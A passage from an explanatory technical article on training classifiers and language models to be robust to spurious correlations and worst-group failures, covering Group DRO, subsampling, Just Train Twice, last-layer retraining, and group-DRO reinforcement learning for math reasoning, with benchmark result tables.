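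The result is puzzling, because a large model could do whatever the small one does and then memorize the training examples the small one gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues propose that training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. To fit the training data perfectly, a bird classifier could rely on the *core feature*, the bird itself, and memorize the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. Or it could rely on the background and memorize the images of birds in unusual places. If the background is easy to recognize and few images show birds in unusual places, the second solution requires less memorization.

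Their simulation has 3,000 training points, and the spurious attribute matches the label for 90% of them. The spurious features reveal the attribute almost perfectly. The core features are much noisier, and even their average points to the wrong label about 16% of the time. A model that uses the spurious features therefore has to memorize roughly 300 points, while one that uses the core features has to memorize about 480. The large models behaved as if they used the spurious features, with a worst-group error of around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With balanced groups, a model that used the spurious features would have to memorize 1,500 points, and larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. Larger models also did better when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise.

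The paper proves a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a great many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in any two examples is nearly perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorize an example by adding weight in the direction of its noise, with hardly any effect on other predictions. Each memorized example adds to the squared size of the weights. Relying on the spurious feature requires a squared size of at most

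a constant + (another constant) × (number of minority examples),

while relying on the core feature requires at least a constant times the number of *all* examples. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the perfectly fitting classifier with the smallest weights, so a small enough minority leads to the spurious solution. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least 2/3, worse than guessing, compared with less than 1/4 for a classifier with no noise features. It assumes that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, a far smaller share than in Waterbirds or CelebA, so for realistic proportions the case rests on the experiments.

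The same convergence result explains why upweighting fails in this setting. Once a linear classifier can separate the training data, it ends up at the same solution whatever weights the groups have. What does make a difference is *subsampling*, which randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In the simulation, cutting the majority to 300 points would leave 600 in total. The core solution would then memorize only about 95 of them, while the spurious solution would still memorize 300.

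On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best network trained with upweighting on the full data was the narrowest one, with a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Both methods had a higher average error than ERM, which got as low as 4.6%. A strong weight penalty also lowered the worst-group error of large upweighted models, in line with the 2019 paper, but on CelebA a small model still did best.

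### What later theory changes

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A core feature could also be perfectly reliable but harder to learn. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) analyzed such a case in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their core feature fully predicts the label, but a model learns the spurious one faster because its scale is five times larger. When the examples had no individual noise, ERM first used the spurious feature, made errors on the minority and eventually switched to the core feature. With noise, the model memorized the minority instead and had no errors left to correct. A solution based on the core feature would not have needed any memorization here, so the number of memorized examples can't be the whole explanation. The size of the weights, which the 2020 proof uses, is probably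 the better guide, since a feature on a smaller scale needs larger weights.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides evidence that memorization plays a role, tracing accuracy on minority examples to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples but had little effect on majority examples.

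The finding about model size concerns only upweighted training. Under ERM, worst-group error on CelebA was above 50% at every width. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ERM across several kinds of image and language models and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. They recommend larger pretrained models to developers who don't have group labels.

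Regularization needs a similar qualification, because a penalty alone doesn't protect against spurious correlations. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression under ERM. It measures how much a model's output still follows the original label after someone replaces the main object with an unrelated one, such as a truck in front of a boat's blue background. With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty, the expected reliance on the background is zero. It grows as the penalty increases, and falls again only when the penalty is large. Under some conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the best average test loss lies in the range where reliance is still growing. The paper also proves that a certain type of overparameterized model behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, so it can rely on the background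 even when the developer adds no penalty. These findings don't contradict the Group DRO results, because ERM doesn't reweight the groups, and they fit the fall in ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% under a strong penalty.

Upweighting can also beat subsampling when the model is too small to fit the data perfectly. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining only a network's last layer, which often has fewer parameters than there are examples. Their theory covers rare classes rather than groups defined by a spurious attribute. The usual weight for a class that makes up 20% of the data is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives 7, and with two or more for every five, no finite weight equalizes the errors. Where a suitable weight exists, upweighting has the lower error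 because it keeps all the data. The failure of upweighting in 2020 thus seems limited to models that can separate their training data.

The need to combine reweighting with regularization also appears in at least one newer language model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.2-3B was trained with a related reweighting method, a stronger weight penalty improved results for every group examined and narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

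## Training with few group labels, and later uses

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and these labels can be expensive to collect. To label online comments, for example, someone has to note every demographic group that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs group labels only on a much smaller validation set. Liang was a co-author, as were Sagawa and Koh from the Group DRO team.

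### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice has three steps:

1. Train an ERM model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Add extra copies of those examples to the training set, and train a second model with ERM.

The method relies on the fact that restrained ERM models tend to fail on rare groups, so the first model must stop training before it fits every example. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse outside that range.

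The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. It comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts that Liang also co-authored.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
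| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. It almost matched Group DRO on CivilComments, but Group DRO was at a disadvantage there. The benchmark has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of a toxicity label and one of eight mentioned identities. Group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues had to train it on four coarser groups instead.

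Judging from the published rates, the first model misclassified about 260 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. These included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, as intended, but more than half were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. Liu and colleagues think this happened because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without the extra copies of the waterbird-on-water images, but by only 0.7 points when every misclassified image was replaced with a random one from the same group. So the method seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups and the classes, and it makes little difference which images within each group get the extra weight.

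### Why chasing the highest losses helps less

CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO, in the second row of the table, is closely related to the 2018 method. It minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. The 2018 method's ball of distributions also covers every group of at least that size, but it includes other distributions too, so CVaR DRO's guarantee is at least as tight.

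In the six-point example with α = 1/3, CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss of the two worst points. At the best slope, 1.33, no group with at least a third of the data can have an average loss above 17.8, compared with 23.0 for the chi-squared ball. When the slope is just below 1.33, the two worst points are both in group A, and the next training step raises the slope. When it is just above 1.33, (8, 8) from group B replaces (1, 4) as one of the two worst points, and the next step lowers the slope. This switching does no harm with six points and small steps, but it could cause difficulty in other settings.

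The changing selection seems to matter a lot in neural networks. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO did best with α = 0.2, which selects the fifth of images with the highest losses. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of this selection during training, compared with 19% of the images that Just Train Twice collected. At some points, the selection included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best α was 0.85%, equal to the share of blond men in the training set. But the selection included only 13% of the blond men, so most of the selected images showed other people.

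Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by making Just Train Twice behave more like CVaR DRO. When they collected a new set of errors every 10 or 20 passes during the second stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating every 30 or 50 passes gave 86.8% and 88.6%, no worse than never updating. Frequent updates therefore seem harmful, at least on this dataset, though they leave open why.

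### Labels for choosing the model

Just Train Twice has several settings to tune, including the length of the first stage and the number of copies. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. These reduced accuracies are below those in the table for ERM, which was also tuned with group labels. Choosing by average accuracy tends to favor weaker penalties and longer training, which let a network memorize its rare examples.

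Just Train Twice can work with few group labels. With 119 labelled validation images, it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although with half as many it reached only 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 labelled images were enough for 82.2%. But someone has to know which groups to label, and that requires already suspecting the spurious correlation.

Methods that use group labels in training still need them for choosing a model. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same four datasets. When they chose models without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points for Just Train Twice, 15.6 for ERM and 14.9 for Group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

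### Balanced data and a new last layer

Idrissi and colleagues also asked whether Group DRO and Just Train Twice were better than simply balancing the data. They gave every method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and got these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
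| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Drawing from each class equally often | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The most surprising result is ERM's accuracy on CelebA, which is 79.7% here but 47.2% in the 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues. Both teams chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the difference probably comes from a wider search over settings. The higher ERM accuracy removes much of the apparent advantage of Just Train Twice. Balancing the classes, which needs neither group labels in training nor a first model, did 2.1 points better on average than Just Train Twice. This fits the finding that many of the useful mistakes on Waterbirds came from the rarer class.

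Group DRO's lead over subsampling also mostly disappears, and subsampling took about a seventh of the computing time. The exception is MultiNLI, where Group DRO beat every other method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the spurious feature, negation words, helps with only a small part of the data. These words occur in about 7% of the training pairs. The 2019 comparison with upweighting gave a similar result.

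Exact balance may not be necessary either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. Equal group sizes gave an average group accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%. Someone collecting new data could therefore aim for the nearest good mix. The calculation assumes that the features have bell-shaped distributions and that the spurious feature is exactly as informative as the core one.

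Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed even less of the training. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray, which leaves only two groups, one for each type of bird. The same change raised the score of a network trained without any birds in unusual places from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into a prediction, gave too much weight to the background.

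The remedy is to keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain the last one on a small set with groups of equal size. This set should be separate from the training data. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the last layer of one Waterbirds network and reached 73.8% with balanced training images and 92.5% with balanced validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger, the gap was only 1.8 points.

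Retraining the last layer can't add a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core feature well in a test with artificial images, where that feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one and the two always agreed during training. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

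### Results in 2026

Newer methods try to work without any group labels. The table combines worst-group accuracies collected by Wang and colleagues with those for the SAGE method from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026).

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
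| SAGE | None | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | – |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Just Train Twice | None | For choosing the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | None | For fitting and choosing | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | None | For fitting and choosing | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | All examples | For choosing the model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

Most of these figures come from the original papers, which used different procedures, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, Group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds in one paper and 87.1% in another. Still, XRM, which infers the groups and then runs Group DRO with them, performs nearly as well as Group DRO with true group labels. So the need for validation labels that Liu and colleagues found in 2021 seems to be a limitation of the methods they tested.

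SAGE sorts the training images into clusters with a pretrained vision model, then fine-tunes an image generator to produce more images like those in each cluster. It adds generated images from sparse clusters to the training set and retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. The method depends on the spurious feature being visible enough to shape the clusters. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect only pose or lighting.

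ProME splits the training examples into two halves by how well the network's features support their labels, and penalizes differences in loss between the halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. On Waterbirds, most of the gain appears to come from the retraining. Four variants of ProME differed by 12.2 points before retraining but only 1.25 afterwards, when the variant without the penalty did as well as the full method.

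### Eight images per minority group

Many developers will have less data than the standard benchmarks provide. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used much smaller datasets, including microscope images of tissue and ovarian follicles. In eight of their nine tests, a network had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. The validation set had two images from each minority group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

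They first trained each network with ERM and then applied the correction methods to it. Averaged over the nine tests, worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after Group DRO. A method that generates altered images to fill out the minority groups reached 63%, using a model trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. Group DRO's results varied widely. It raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% in one version of the test on tissue images from two hospitals, but by less than three points on CelebA hair color.

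Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that were already trained, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had used it from the start of fine-tuning. Most of these networks already fitted their training images perfectly, so Group DRO had little left to improve, as in the unregularized runs of 2019. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. This worked reliably only on their simplest dataset and failed for gender in CelebA.

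### Fairness with and without demographic data

The 2018 method gives more weight to any example with a high loss, including a mislabeled one. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) kept its Rawlsian aim and its assumption that the developer doesn't know the groups, but used a second model, the adversary, to set the weights. The adversary computes them from the labels and from features other than protected ones such as race or sex. It learns to raise the weighted loss, while the main model learns to lower it.

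Examples with similar features and the same label should therefore get similar weights, which makes it harder for one mislabelled example to dominate. The change resembles Hu and colleagues' reweighting of whole categories, but it doesn't require the categories to be supplied. Lahoti and colleagues reported notable improvements for the worst-off protected groups on several datasets. However, their approach can only help a group that can be partly identified from the other features, whereas the 2018 guarantee covers every large enough group.

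More recently, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) returned to known groups and combined worst-group training with *differential privacy*, which guarantees that the finished model reveals very little about whether any one person's data was in the training set. The usual way to achieve this is to cap each example's influence on a training step and add random noise. The cap conflicts with worst-group training, which works by giving some examples more influence.

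They solve this by drawing more examples from the groups that need more weight, and lowering the cap on each example as a group's sampling rate rises. In their experiments, this gave substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering overall accuracy. But their privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label, not their group membership. So it would not reassure a user who declines to state their ethnicity, and such missing information was one reason for the 2018 approach.

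### Difficulty as a group in language-model training

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti and colleagues, including Zhenwen Liang of Tencent, used Group DRO to train language models on mathematics. In the standard procedure, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to give the answers that did better than the others on the same problem. Every problem gets the same number of attempts, so much of the computing goes into problems the model can already solve.

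A group here consists of problems that are about equally hard for the current model. For each problem, the method tracks how often at least one of eight attempts has recently succeeded. It then sorts the problems into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Nobody has to label the groups, and problems change bins as the model improves. The paper tests two ways of using the bins:

- Prompt-GDRO gives a bin a weight that grows exponentially with its recent average loss, much like the group weights in Group DRO.
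- Rollout-GDRO keeps the average at four attempts per problem but shifts attempts to bins where they reduce the noise in training most. In theory, a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

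| Model size | Standard training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are gains in overall performance, not worst-group performance, measured at the best point of each training run. A smaller experiment measured the worst group's single-attempt accuracy on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. That accuracy was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a simpler form of Group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

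Reweighting can do little for the hardest problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the answers get the same reward, so comparing them doesn't show the model which to prefer. The training signal is then zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a larger weight.
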